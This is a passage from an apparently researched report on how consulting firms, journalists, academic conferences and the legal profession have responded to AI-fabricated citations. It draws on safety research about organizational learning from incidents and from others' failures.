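Consultants and academic researchers have repeated publicized AI errors much as lawyers have. Journalists and authors probably have too, but there is little evidence about them. Good counts of these errors exist only for academic research. The share of medical papers with a fabricated reference rose about tenfold from 2023 to early 2026.

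### Consulting firms

In December 2024 the Australian government hired Deloitte to review the computer system it uses to enforce rules on welfare recipients. The report came out in July 2025. In August a journalist asked the government about errors that a welfare academic had noticed in the references. Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations describe the errors. The report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that they do not exist, and it gave a real article an invented title. It also contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment, according to Fortune (2025).

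Deloitte's explanation resembles those of the law firms. Its staff had used AI to summarize a court case and to complete and format citations, the same supposedly clerical task that went wrong at Latham & Watkins. Deloitte had a policy on telling clients about AI use, but its staff hadn't followed it. According to the department, they first apologized for poorly transcribed references without mentioning AI. The department demanded back the last payment of A$97,587, about 22% of the A$439,000 price given in Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025).

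Similar errors soon came to light at all of the Big Four accounting and consulting firms.

| Firm | Document | Written or published | Errors publicized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte Australia | Review of a welfare system | July 2025 | August 2025 |
| Deloitte Canada | Plan for a shortage of nurses and doctors | By November 2025 | November 2025 |
| EY Canada | Study of loyalty programs | 2025 | May 2026 |
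| KPMG | Report on AI | October 2025 | June 2026 |
| PwC Middle East | Four reports on AI and electric vehicles | 2024 to 2026 | July 2026 |

The Canadian plan cited fake studies under the names of real researchers, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). AB magazine, an accountants' trade publication, reports that up to 60% of the references in EY's study were hallucinated. KPMG's report made false claims about how the bank UBS and Britain's National Health Service used AI, according to The Next Web's *PwC sells advice on using AI responsibly* (2026). A PwC report promoted one of the firm's products by claiming that governments in four countries relied on it, but The Decoder says no evidence supports this. In November 2026, *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (Cawley, 2026) reported an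 accusation that an Accenture paper contained as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

The dates only partly support the impression that one firm after another ignored the same warning. Deloitte had almost certainly done most of the work on the Canadian plan before its Australian refund made world news in October 2025. KPMG published its report that same month, and EY's also dates from 2025. At least one of PwC's reports is from 2026, which makes it the clearest case of a firm repeating an error its competitors already knew about.

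A fairer criticism is that the firms don't seem to have rechecked reports they had already published. KPMG's report stayed up for about eight months after Deloitte's refund. PwC's were still uncorrected in late July, after both EY and KPMG had withdrawn theirs. One PwC footnote had a link with a tag showing that it came from ChatGPT. The tag doesn't prove the source was false, but anyone could have found the tag with a text search and checked the footnote.

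### Newspapers and books

In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list recommending books that don't exist. A year later, according to Scientific American, a writer acknowledged that AI had fabricated or misattributed more than half a dozen quotations in *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI shapes public discourse. Given the book's subject, the writer presumably knew that AI makes things up.

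These two episodes can't show whether such errors are becoming more common. Nobody appears to have audited newspapers or books for them on a large scale. That would be hard because, while software can look up a reference in a database, a quotation from an interview may exist only in the reporter's notes.

### Research papers

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues searched about 2.5 million biomedical papers for references to work that doesn't exist, and published the results in The Lancet in May 2026. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had such a reference. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* reports that the rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

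Unlike Charlotin's list of court decisions, this audit has a denominator, so it shows that the rate rose for papers in general. The rate may not have risen for papers written with AI.

The true rate is probably higher than Topaz's. According to HealthDay (2026), his team checked only references with a PubMed identifier, a serial number for medical papers, and left out the other 23%. Invented papers often have no such number. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) notes that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in a little over three years of papers. For much the same archive, Yin estimated 8,140 in August 2025 alone. Yin measured how far the number of untraceable references had risen above its level before ChatGPT, so the estimate could include some that became untraceable for other reasons. Still, two careful audits of similar material produced very different counts,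 which is a reason to be wary of any single one.

Researchers who study language models also make this mistake. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined every paper from three leading conferences on language processing. They found at least one hallucinated reference in 20 papers (0.28%) from 2024 and 275 (2.59%) from 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 confirmed hallucinated references at the main American conference on computing education in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

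Yin's results also resemble Pfefferkorn's finding that most of the lawyers caught work alone or in small firms. Fabricated references are more common in papers by small teams and by authors with few earlier publications. On arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, senior authors on affected papers had published 62% less than those on comparable papers. Yin's evidence is better than the law-firm figures because Yin compared papers from the same field and time. Small teams may have nobody to catch the error, and newcomers may not know the literature well enough to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist.

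Most of these papers were written too early to show that researchers ignored their own field's scandal. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI text, publicized 50 hallucinated citations in submissions to the AI conference ICLR in December 2025. A month later, *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, by Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, reported the same problem at another leading AI conference. It affected at least 53 accepted papers, about 1% of those GPTZero analyzed. Before these reports, researchers had heard many general warnings, including *Mata*, but no comparable story about their own conferences.

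The 2026 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is a better test, since authors presumably finished their papers after the NeurIPS story. ACL said in a statement that its organizers found citations to nonexistent publications in the final versions of more than 100 accepted papers. Sakai and colleagues had found 86 affected papers at the previous year's conference, including its workshops, but their search was narrower. So it is unclear whether authors had become more careless, but the publicity clearly hadn't solved the problem.

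### Who looks for the errors

Law may look worse than other professions partly because it is better at catching these errors.

| Type of document | Who tends to find the errors | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Court filings | Opposing lawyers, law clerks and judges | The judge, if a party raises the problem |
| Consultants' reports for governments | Outside academics and journalists | The firm, if the client presses it |
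| Consultants' marketing reports | GPTZero and newspapers | Nobody |
| Research papers | Reviewers, organizers and auditors | The conference or journal, under its own rules |
| Newspapers and books | Readers and other journalists | Nobody |

A lawyer has a lot to gain from exposing an opponent's fake citation, but a consultant's client may have a reason to keep quiet about one. Tania Rishniw, the Australian official who demanded the refund, wrote to Deloitte that the errors created "reputational risk for both the department and Deloitte". The department pursued the matter firmly, but only after the journalist's email. Chris Rudge, the academic who raised the alarm, researches health and welfare law and so was unusually likely to notice citations to books that a colleague had never written. Outsiders with that knowledge may never see a consultant's confidential report to a private company.

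The errors in the marketing reports became public because GPTZero looked for them. The company has a commercial interest in finding errors at famous firms, although the Financial Times verified the ones at PwC. The Big Four have published hundreds of such reports about AI, according to The Next Web. Nobody can calculate an error rate from the known cases without knowing how many reports GPTZero checked.

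Academic reviewers are supposed to read critically, but they usually have little time, and checking references is a small part of the job. Of the affected papers that Sakai and colleagues found, about two-thirds had only one or two suspicious references, in a field where the typical paper has 39 references in total. Yin compared preprints on the biology server bioRxiv that had untraceable references with their published journal versions, and estimated that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained.

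No one has measured the equivalent figure for courts, but opposing lawyers probably catch more errors than journal reviewers do. Differences in the number of known errors between law and consulting or journalism mostly reflect how hard people have looked for them.

Professions also differ in what happens after someone finds an error. A court can apply Rule 11. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026) recounts that computer scientists were still arguing in January 2026 about whether to retract the affected NeurIPS papers or let the authors correct them.

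### Did any organization change its procedure?

No organization outside law clearly meets all three criteria: a publicized failure, a lasting change afterward, and evidence that the change worked. A few meet some of them.

Consulting firms have mostly responded by correcting the documents. Deloitte's chief risk officer oversaw a review of the Australian report, and PwC said it was "updating a limited number of supporting citations". Either firm may have changed its internal checks without announcing it.

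The Australian government's new AI plan requires consultants on two large supplier panels to declare any planned use of AI when they bid, the Oberon Review reported. Contract templates from the Department of Finance let an agency refuse AI altogether. If the agency allows it, the consultant must use only approved tools, check their output and keep detailed records, which should make it easier to find out what went wrong. A duty to declare AI use probably wouldn't have prevented Deloitte's errors, since its staff had ignored a similar rule of their own firm. The new clauses also leave the checking to the consultant.

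Authors who submit unchecked AI output to arXiv, such as hallucinated references, now risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026). Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that research-integrity experts welcomed the policy but warned that arXiv may be unable to enforce it at scale. Yin's figures support this warning. In data from before the policy, an estimated 78.8% of nonexistent references got past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists.

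Two AI conferences went further and arranged to inspect submissions. NeurIPS (2026) had a detection company test whether position papers followed its published limits on AI-written text, and decided to reject 178 submissions, or 18.4%. That check didn't cover references, and the figure depends on the detector being right. GPTZero's chief executive told Fortune (2026) that ICLR had hired the company to look for fabricated citations in future submissions. This is the most direct link between an exposed failure and a new check, though the evidence for it comes from the company selling the check.

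ACL has the best evidence of a check that caught errors. Before publishing the 2026 papers, its organizers ran software over the references, and senior reviewers then confirmed by hand that the flagged works didn't exist. A study by Sakai and colleagues shows why both steps matter. Their software narrowed 741,656 references to 4,104 suspicious ones, few enough for people to examine, but only one in ten flagged papers contained a hallucinated reference.

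ACL then rejected the papers, even though some authors might already have booked travel. Sakai and colleagues had recommended automated checks but advised against immediate penalties, partly because authors can copy a bad reference from Google Scholar without using AI themselves.

ACL could do this because its organizers can refuse a paper at the last step before publication, even if its authors learned nothing from the news. ACL doesn't explain in its statement what prompted the check, so the earlier publicity is only a likely cause. The statement also covers only one year's conference, and next year's organizers will have to decide whether to repeat the check.

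## What has to happen between an incident and a changed routine, and where does it stop?

For news of a failure to change an organization's routines, someone there has to find the causes, choose a remedy, carry it out and check that it works. Safety researchers call this sequence learning from incidents, and many organizations stop after the first part. A former British safety regulator writes in Human Factors 101's *Remembering Trevor Kletz* (2020) that many companies confuse communicating a lesson with learning it. Alerts and newsletters spread the details of an accident, but companies learn the lesson only if something about the work changes. Reading about *Mata* would not meet this standard, but ACL's reference check would if its organizers keep using it.

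### Correcting an error or the assumption behind it

The American scholars Chris Argyris and Donald Schön defined learning as detecting and correcting errors, according to Robinson's *Single and Double Loop Learning*. By an error they meant any mismatch between what people intended and what happened. They thought people could correct errors in two ways, and Argyris (1982) explains both with a thermostat in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*. A thermostat set to 68 degrees turns the heat on when the room gets too cold. This is single-loop learning, because the thermostat corrects the temperature without checking whether 68 degrees is the right setting. Double-loop learning would include that check.

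K&L Gates's first response in *Lacey* was single-loop learning, because its lawyers removed the two authorities the special master had queried but still assumed the rest of the research was sound. Butler Snow's new check of every citation before filing comes closer to double-loop learning, because its lawyers are no longer supposed to assume that whoever added a citation had checked it.

Most responses to fabricated citations have been single-loop learning. *Improving organisational safety through better learning from incidents and accidents* (Drupsteen-Sint, 2014) gives training employees in a particular behavior as an example of this kind of learning. A course on AI teaches a lawyer to verify citations, but it doesn't change whatever made it easy to file without verifying them. The course may still be enough for a lawyer whose only problem was not knowing that chatbots invent cases.

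Argyris thought that organizations do very little double-loop learning, and that it becomes especially hard when "someone or some department is going to get in trouble". A lawyer answering an order to show cause faces that risk. Argyris describes the top managers of a large newspaper, who treated each other as rivals and believed that a clearer structure and tighter financial reporting would fix this. A year later some errors had disappeared, but the more difficult ones remained, hidden by the new financial system. His evidence comes from organizations he studied himself, without a comparison group, so it can't show how common this is.

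Argyris and Schön also distinguished what people say guides their work (their espoused theory) from what actually guides it (their theory-in-use). Gordon Rees's espoused theory was that its lawyers verify AI output. Its management learned from a judge that Cassie Preston's theory-in-use was different.

### Thirteen steps

Linda Drupsteen-Sint, a safety researcher at the Dutch institute TNO, built on this work to divide learning from incidents into five phases and 13 steps. The legal examples in the table are hypothetical and not hers.

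| Phase | Steps | Example for a fabricated citation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | 1. Report the incident<br>2. Register it | A lawyer tells the firm's general counsel, who logs it |
| Investigating and analyzing | 3. Decide how deeply to investigate<br>4. Establish the facts<br>5. Analyze the causes | Someone outside the case traces each draft and asks why nobody opened the decision |
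| Planning interventions | 6. Rank the causes<br>7. Draw up recommendations<br>8. Choose among them<br>9. Plan specific actions | The firm decides that every draft needs copies of the cited cases, and names the person who will collect them |
| Intervening | 10. Carry out the actions<br>11. Monitor them | Staff collect the copies, and a manager notices when some are missing |
| Evaluating | 12. Evaluate whether the actions worked<br>13. Evaluate the learning process | Months later, someone checks a sample of filed briefs and asks whether the firm could have acted sooner |

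The first phase can start with an incident at another organization, so *Mata* could in principle have set off this process at any law firm.

Drupsteen-Sint stresses that a problem in one step weakens all the later ones. As an illustration, if each of the 13 steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed would be 0.9¹³, or about 25%. The steps probably aren't independent, because a firm that investigates carefully is also more likely to plan carefully, and that would make the chance higher. It would be as high as 90% if the same nine firms in ten did every step right.

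By the same arithmetic, perfecting the first two steps would achieve little. If news coverage were so good that every firm heard about every incident and recorded it, a firm would still have only a 31% chance of completing the remaining steps. To finish the whole process nine times in ten, it would need to get each step right more than 99% of the time.

### Where companies get stuck

Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot surveyed members of the Dutch Society for Safety Science to find the weak steps (*Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, 2013). They analyzed 303 complete responses from safety professionals in seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and government. The survey used an earlier version of the model, with 11 steps in four stages. Respondents said whether their organization had formally arranged each step and how well it worked in practice.

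Almost all of them (98%) had a formal arrangement for reporting incidents, but only 53% had one for evaluating the remedies. Evaluation was named as the main bottleneck by 20%, and reporting by 19%. Respondents commented that evaluations often checked only whether someone had carried out the remedy. A law firm would be doing the same if it confirmed that everyone had attended the AI course but didn't look at any briefs.

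Drupsteen and colleagues also estimated that organizations use less than 10% of what they could learn from incidents. They multiplied the shares of respondents who said each stage worked well (65%, 60%, 51% and 38%) to get 7.6%. The survey can't establish that figure, because respondents who were happy with one stage may also have been happy with the others. The share of organizations that do all four stages well could be anywhere from zero to 38%. Even 38% would be low for organizations that employ safety professionals.

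The researchers then studied three large Dutch companies, reading their documents and interviewing people from senior managers to employee representatives. They found no example of a company evaluating whether a remedy had prevented later incidents. Planning was also weak. Nobody ranked the many actions proposed after investigations and audits, so the companies carried out the ones they had time and money for. They often did not address the more complicated causes.

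Planning stood out more clearly in the discussions that Drupsteen and Hasle (2014), in *Why do organizations not learn from incidents?*, held with employees of seven organizations. Four were chemical companies, and the others were a manufacturer, a builder and a contractor at a chemical plant. About ten people took part in each, mainly from operations and maintenance. They gave five kinds of reasons for failing to learn:

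- lack of time
- fear of negative consequences, such as blame or extra work
- beliefs, such as the idea that every incident is unique
- lack of knowledge and competence
- little sense of urgency

None of the groups discussed evaluation, the step that safety professionals had most often named as the bottleneck. Employees may not notice that evaluation is missing if their company has never done it.

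All five reasons have parallels in law, and the belief that every incident is unique may limit the effect of publicity most. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns readers not to see sanctioned lawyers as careless, unprofessional and "not like 'us'". The safety researchers Richard Cook and David Woods call this habit "distancing through differencing", which is also the title of their book chapter, *Distancing Through Differencing*. A partner at a large firm could read about *Mata*, notice that Schwartz had no Westlaw account and had never used ChatGPT before, and conclude that the case had no bearing on their own work.

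These studies have serious limits as a guide to law firms. They cover Dutch organizations, mostly industrial and construction companies, and rely largely on what people said about their own workplaces. The companies in the case studies and focus groups had volunteered, presumably because they cared about learning, so others may do worse. The health and safety manager invited the focus-group participants and sat in on the discussions, which may have discouraged criticism. Drupsteen-Sint acknowledges that she didn't test which of the conditions for learning matter most. The five reasons are worth looking for in a law firm, but they may not matter equally there.

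### Memory, or a system for remembering

Trevor Kletz, the first technical safety adviser at the British chemical company ICI, argued that organizations have no memory. *Lessons from Disaster* (Kletz, 1993) describes similar accidents recurring within the same companies. The people who remember an accident move to other jobs, and their successors remove a precaution because they don't know what it was for. Kletz also argued that accidents usually happen because people fail to use knowledge they already have.

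His point about memory doesn't explain much about fabricated citations so far, because only three years have passed since *Mata* and judges, bar associations and reporters still mention it often. His point about unused knowledge fits much better. The other side had given Hall, the Alabama lawyer, a list of his nonexistent cases, and he cited one of them again. Forgetting may become a bigger problem if AI tools get so reliable that a new generation of lawyers sees no reason for the checks.

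Cooke (2003), in *Learning from Incidents*, offered an explanation for Kletz's observation. Cooke, a former safety director at a chemical company, argued that organizations repeat accidents because they lack an effective incident learning system, which would serve as their memory. This is close to true by definition, because he defines such a system as whatever enables an organization to get useful information from incidents and improve. His list of its parts is more useful:

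- noticing incidents and responding to them
- reporting
- investigation
- working out how the causes fit together
- recommendations
- telling others, and recalling earlier incidents
- corrective action

Cooke writes that if any link is missing, no learning from that incident takes place. He tested the idea with a computer simulation of the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, where an explosion killed 26 miners in 1992. The simulation shows how his theory would work, but since he wrote the equations himself, it isn't evidence that real systems behave that way.

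Cooke also explains why a good system may produce more reported incidents. The expected loss over a period is the expected number of incidents multiplied by their average severity. If people start reporting small errors they caught in time, the number rises and the average severity falls. He cites a study in which better-performing nursing units reported more errors than the others. It would likewise be a good sign if a law firm's log showed many invented cases that someone deleted before filing.

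American aviation has most of these parts, and different organizations run them. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can report mistakes and near misses in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it so that people don't have to report themselves to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details before they share what they learn. If someone broke a rule inadvertently and reported it within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents.

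A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, determines their probable cause, recommends changes and tracks whether anyone adopts them. It can't fine a pilot or make the FAA act. Federal law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, so witnesses and companies have less reason to treat the investigation as a trial. Several countries have set up similar boards for major industrial disasters, according to *Learning lessons from chemical incidents*, from the European Commission's research center.

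### Fault without causes

The legal profession is very good at the first phase. Courts publish their orders, reporters write about them, Charlotin lists them and bar associations retell them. For example, NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), a Washington state bar blog post, describes a family dispute over an Oregon winery in which the plaintiffs' lawyers filed three briefs over five months with 15 fake cases and eight fabricated quotations. The post recommends such extreme examples as "the best teaching tools" because they bring all the lessons together.

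In industry, this kind of retelling normally follows an investigation. As Margaryan, Littlejohn and Stanton describe the usual process, an organization investigates the causes, works out what should change, and then circulates "learning points". The legal profession usually bases its learning points on a sanctions order, whose main purpose is to decide who broke a rule and what the penalty should be.

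Such an order can establish the facts very well. Judge Manasco reconstructed which Butler Snow lawyer edited which draft and when. But a judge has no need to pursue facts that don't affect fault. Castel recorded that Schwartz's firm had only limited access to federal cases through its research service, but he had to decide whether two lawyers had acted in bad faith. A safety investigator would have asked how many small firms had the same gap and whether cheap access would prevent more errors than a fine. The people who know most about what happened also face punishment, and Argyris expected people in that situation to keep errors hidden.

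No American court, bar or insurer appears to have taken on the safety board's role for fabricated citations. An insurer could be doing so privately, since claim files are confidential. The publicly known efforts measure something else or start at a later stage.

Salem Reporter's *AI-generated erroneous court filings are ‘rapidly escalating,’ Oregon appeals judge warns* describes how the chief judge of Oregon's Court of Appeals told judges and staff to track the time they spend on fabricated authority. This will show how much of the court's time the problem takes, but not why it happens. In Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), Oliver Roberts, who teaches law and runs an AI company, points out that the federal courts have no central record of AI-related sanctions. He wants Congress to require one, as it already does for certain sanctions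 in bankruptcy cases. A central record would make it easier to choose cases for closer study, but it wouldn't replace that study.

Insurers have a financial reason to care about causes. In a 2026 survey of 13 companies that insure lawyers, seven reported an increase in AI-related claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). Many now ask firms extra questions about AI. These questions could push a firm to improve, or just to write a policy. Drupsteen-Sint similarly criticizes safety audits that concentrate on documents, because they examine what the organization says it does. Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, could have given an insurer excellent answers shortly before it filed its motion.

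Some insurers are instead limiting what they cover. Insurance Insider's *Lawyers test case for professional liability AI risks* describes lawyers as the first target for sweeping AI exclusions. However, an expert in IA Magazine's *How Generative AI Is Reshaping Professional Liability Risk for Law Firms* says the great majority of law firms' policies have no express AI exclusion. An insurer that excludes AI claims has less reason to find out how to prevent them.

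In nearly every incident on Charlotin's list, the obvious cause is that the lawyer didn't open the cases. But lawyers skip this step for different reasons, which need different remedies. LoDuca trusted a colleague, Cranford didn't check his supervisor's citations, and Latham's reviewers did open the article but missed its wrong title and authors. Investigating every incident would be a waste, and Drupsteen-Sint's third step, deciding how deeply to investigate, exists because most need only a brief look. Twenty or thirty careful studies by someone with no power to punish would probably reveal most of the common patterns.

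A confidential reporting system would add information about near misses, which don't appear in court orders. A lawyer who finds two invented cases in a draft knows which check caught them, but currently has no reason to tell anyone outside the firm. Such reports couldn't establish how often errors occur, because reporting would be voluntary. Lawyers also have a duty to correct false statements they have made to a court, so a confidential report couldn't replace telling the judge about a fake case, and the system would work best for errors that lawyers caught before filing.

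### Who does the rest for a lawyer working alone?

A large firm can give the later phases to its general counsel or a committee. About half of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample were solo practices, where all 13 steps fall to the person who made the mistake. Drupsteen-Sint notes that one person could complete the steps in theory. But a solo lawyer would be investigating their own conduct, probably while short of time and worried about discipline, and nobody else would notice if they stopped after the apology.

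Oregon comes closest to having an organization that could help. The Oregon State Bar Professional Liability Fund has been the mandatory primary malpractice insurer for the state's lawyers in private practice since 1978, and the fund's *Who We Are* calls it unique in the United States. Because coverage is mandatory, the fund insures even solo lawyers who would never hire a safety consultant, and it can learn from claims across the state.

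The fund also views errors much as safety researchers do. In *Beyond the Silver Bullet*, an article in the fund's newsletter, Dao (2026) writes that malpractice usually arises when several risks overlap, such as a poor calendar system, rushed legal work and personal stress. Dao describes most claims related to practice management as "failures of process" rather than of legal knowledge. The fund runs a program to help lawyers improve their systems for deadlines, files and workflow, and it reviews its checklists and other practice aids every two years. Its *Generative AI Policy Development Guidelines for Law Firms* (2026) recommend a rule against using general-purpose AI tools to generate citations.

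This helps a solo lawyer with planning, the phase where Drupsteen and Hasle's groups saw the most difficulties, but the lawyer still has to carry out the plan and find out whether it works. Sanctions may not bring the lawyer to the fund's attention, because its coverage excludes them. Heather Bowman, the fund's general counsel, explains in the same issue as Dao that paying lawyers' sanctions would weaken their deterrent effect. The exclusion is sensible, but because the fund doesn't have to pay a fine for fabricated citations, it has less reason to look into what happened.

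Courts sometimes require a second lawyer to sign. Alabama's Supreme Court now requires this for anything Hall files there, which gives someone else a reason to check the filing, though the co-signers in *Wadsworth* never saw the motion. People who represent themselves have no co-signer. A tenant who goes to court once has no routine to change afterward, and the next tenant will probably never hear what went wrong. The court handles both cases, so any lasting change would have to be in its own forms, instructions and checks.

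## When do people and organizations learn from someone else's failure?

People and organizations sometimes learn from other people's failures, which researchers call vicarious learning. Studies of heart surgeons and freight railroads found that their results improved after others failed. But the surgeons seem to have learned only from colleagues at their own hospital, and the railroads had a lot of help from agencies that told them what to change. Most lawyers who read about *Mata* in a newspaper had no colleague who had made the same mistake and no agency telling them what to change.

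### Surgeons and their colleagues' patients

In *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, KC, Staats and Gino (2013) used data on 6,516 operations to follow 71 Massachusetts surgeons for ten years as they took up a new kind of bypass operation, performed without stopping the heart. The researchers counted an operation as a failure if the patient died in the hospital afterward, which happened about 3% of the time. For each operation, they separately counted the surgeon's earlier successes and failures and those of other surgeons at the same hospital. They estimated how each count related to the patient's chance of dying, adjusting for the patient's health, the date, and lasting differences between surgeons and between hospitals.

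Each earlier death among colleagues' patients was associated with about 3.5% lower odds that a surgeon's own patient would die (coefficient −0.0354, odds ratio about 0.965). An increase of one standard deviation in colleagues' failures was associated with 37.5% better results for the surgeon. By contrast, each of a surgeon's own failures was associated with about 19% higher odds of another death.

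KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, which holds that people tend to blame circumstances when they fail and the person's actions when someone else fails. A surgeon who blames bad luck for a death has no reason to change anything, but one who thinks a colleague made a mistake can try to avoid it. The researchers had no data on what the surgeons thought, so this is only a plausible explanation. It would also fit Hall, the Alabama lawyer who blamed his AI tool and then repeated the error.

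The benefit from colleagues' failures is uncertain because it is significant only at the 10% level, not the usual 5%. Failures at other hospitals had no statistically significant effect. This suggests that closeness matters, but the researchers didn't report a test of whether the two effects differ. Most of the deaths at other hospitals presumably never made the news, so the study can't show what people would have learned from a famous failure.

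### Railroads, mines and airlines

*Aspiration Performance and Railroads' Patterns of Learning from Train Wrecks and Crashes* (Baum and Dahlin, 2007) studied the accident costs of the largest American freight railroads from 1975 to 2001. Railroads learned more from their own experience when their accident rate was close to the level they aimed for, and more from other railroads' experience when it was further away. A lawyer who has never had a citation questioned probably feels they are meeting their own standard, and so may not look for lessons in other lawyers' failures.

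Dahlin and Baum (2025), in *My Accident or Yours?*, returned to the same industry and period to study how railroads learned from accidents. A railroad could analyze its own accidents or copy what others did after theirs. It could also follow the recommendations of an outside agency that had investigated a particular accident, or comply with new regulations based on a pattern of accidents. Railroads learned more from others' accidents than from their own, and they did so through the recommendations and regulations. Dahlin and Baum conclude that failures are "too important to leave for organizations to learn from on their own".

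The main evidence on coal mines is a 2009 study by Peter Madsen. *Opportunity, motivation and ability to learn from failures and errors* (Dahlin, Chuang and Roulet, 2018) summarizes it as finding that mining accidents made later ones less likely, both at the same company and across the industry, and that accidents with higher costs and worse injuries had more effect. By that standard, *Mata* was a minor failure because the penalty was only $5,000, though it was covered like a major one.

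Press coverage can affect whether organizations learn from a failure. Dahlin and colleagues cite work by Vinit Desai, who found that railroads invested more in safety, for example by laying new track, when an accident got more press attention. Coverage spreads information about causes and remedies, and it threatens a company's reputation. But when Desai studied near misses in air traffic control, more coverage was associated with less learning. Dahlin and colleagues suggest that outsiders saw a near miss as an alarming failure, while the controllers saw a success because someone had caught the error in time. The railroads also seem to have been reacting to coverage of their own accidents, which makes them comparable to the firm that filed the *Mata* brief rather than to the thousands of lawyers who read about it.

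Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) report in *Learning from Complexity* that airlines learned more when their accidents had varied causes. They studied 1,346 accidents and less serious incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997 and sorted the causes into 23 categories. They measured variety as −Σ *P* ln *P*, where *P* is the share of causes in each category. An accident with one cause scores 0, and one with four different causes scores ln 4, or about 1.39.

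The average airline had about four accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures. That rate was 0.88 lower when variety within events was one standard deviation higher, and 1.66 lower when variety across events was one standard deviation higher. The number of earlier events mattered much less. In the simplest version of the model, an increase of one standard deviation in that number was associated with a rate only about 0.2 lower.

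An airline executive gave Haunschild and Sullivan an example of why variety might help. One of the airline's pilots took off without removing ice from the plane. Within a year, one of its maintenance crews forgot to replace the engine covers after a repair, and both engines lost oil in flight. Each error could have been blamed on the people involved, but when the airline considered the two together, it realized that it had emphasized leaving on time so much that everyone was hurrying.

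Someone who has read twenty stories about lawyers who trusted ChatGPT may therefore learn little more than someone who has read two. A story about Latham's misformatted article or the cases in the dog-custody order would add more, because the failure happened differently.

Haunschild and Sullivan mainly studied how airlines learn from their own accidents, and the benefit of variety applied mostly to airlines that flew few types of plane. Airlines with mixed fleets seemed to learn from outside experience instead. But the study measured outside experience by the total miles that all airlines had flown, so it is hard to tell whether these airlines learned from others' crashes or benefited from improvements in the planes.

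### Rockets

Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organizations that launch rockets learn more from failures than from successes. They reviewed more than 4,600 launches from 1957 to 2004, of which 426 failed, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later than those that hadn't. After a year, organizations retained 89% of what they had learned from failures and 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates held, after three years they would retain 70% of what they had learned from failures and 4% of what they had learned from successes.

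Those figures come from an organization's own launches. Practitioners' accounts of learning from others are less encouraging. An engineer who helped build a database of launch failures wrote in The Space Review that for about 20 years the industry had "merely been discovering new ways to repeat old failure causes". SpaceX lost three of its first rockets, the Falcon 1, before one succeeded. Another article in The Space Review points out that some of these failures had causes similar to those of earlier failures, in rockets first flown decades before.

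Rocket engineers may have learned something even when a cause of failure recurs, because that cause may have become rarer per launch. But if they still repeat one another's mistakes despite detailed failure reports and a great deal of money at stake, it is less surprising that lawyers do too.

### Can these numbers be trusted?

Some of the apparent learning may be a statistical artifact. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, tested the usual method, which predicts each outcome from running totals of earlier successes and failures. They simulated 1,000 events, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes, so there was no learning to detect. Across 1,000 such simulations, the method still found statistically significant effects far more often than the 5% expected by chance.

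Part of the reason is how the running totals of successes and failures are related. Suppose we group the events by how many failures came before them. Each group except the last is a run of successes ending in one failure, because that failure raises the count and starts the next group. Within a group, failure therefore always comes after the successes, so successes appear to make failure more likely. Across the whole series, the method then makes earlier failures appear to reduce the chance of later ones.

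Bennett and Snyder list the railroad, launch, airline and heart-surgery studies as examples of similar methods, but they didn't rerun those studies. They examined liver transplants with a different method, looking at only the next few operations after each outcome, and found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

This criticism weakens the launch study most, because the artifact would produce the study's main result. The artifact can't explain why heart surgeons did worse after their own failures, since it would make them appear to improve. It also shouldn't create the benefit from colleagues' failures, because a colleague's operations aren't part of the surgeon's own record, though running totals can mislead in other ways. So there is still evidence of learning from others' failures, but it is weaker than the number of studies suggests.

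### Opportunity, motivation and ability

Dahlin and colleagues sort the conditions for learning from failure into three groups. Opportunity means having information about a failure and enough time to analyze it. Motivation is the willingness to act on that information, and ability is the skill and knowledge to use it to change working practices. The three groups overlap, and it isn't known exactly how they combine.

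Publicity mostly gives people the opportunity to learn, and the information it provides can be one-sided. Denrell (2003), in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*, argues that managers learn the wrong lessons from other companies because they no longer see the ones that failed. News about fabricated citations has the opposite bias, since it shows the lawyers who got caught and none of those who found the fake in time. Missing those near-failures could be a real loss. In a study of banks that Dahlin and colleagues describe, banks learned more from other banks' near-failures than from their actual failures, apparently because a bank that recovers can show others how it did so.

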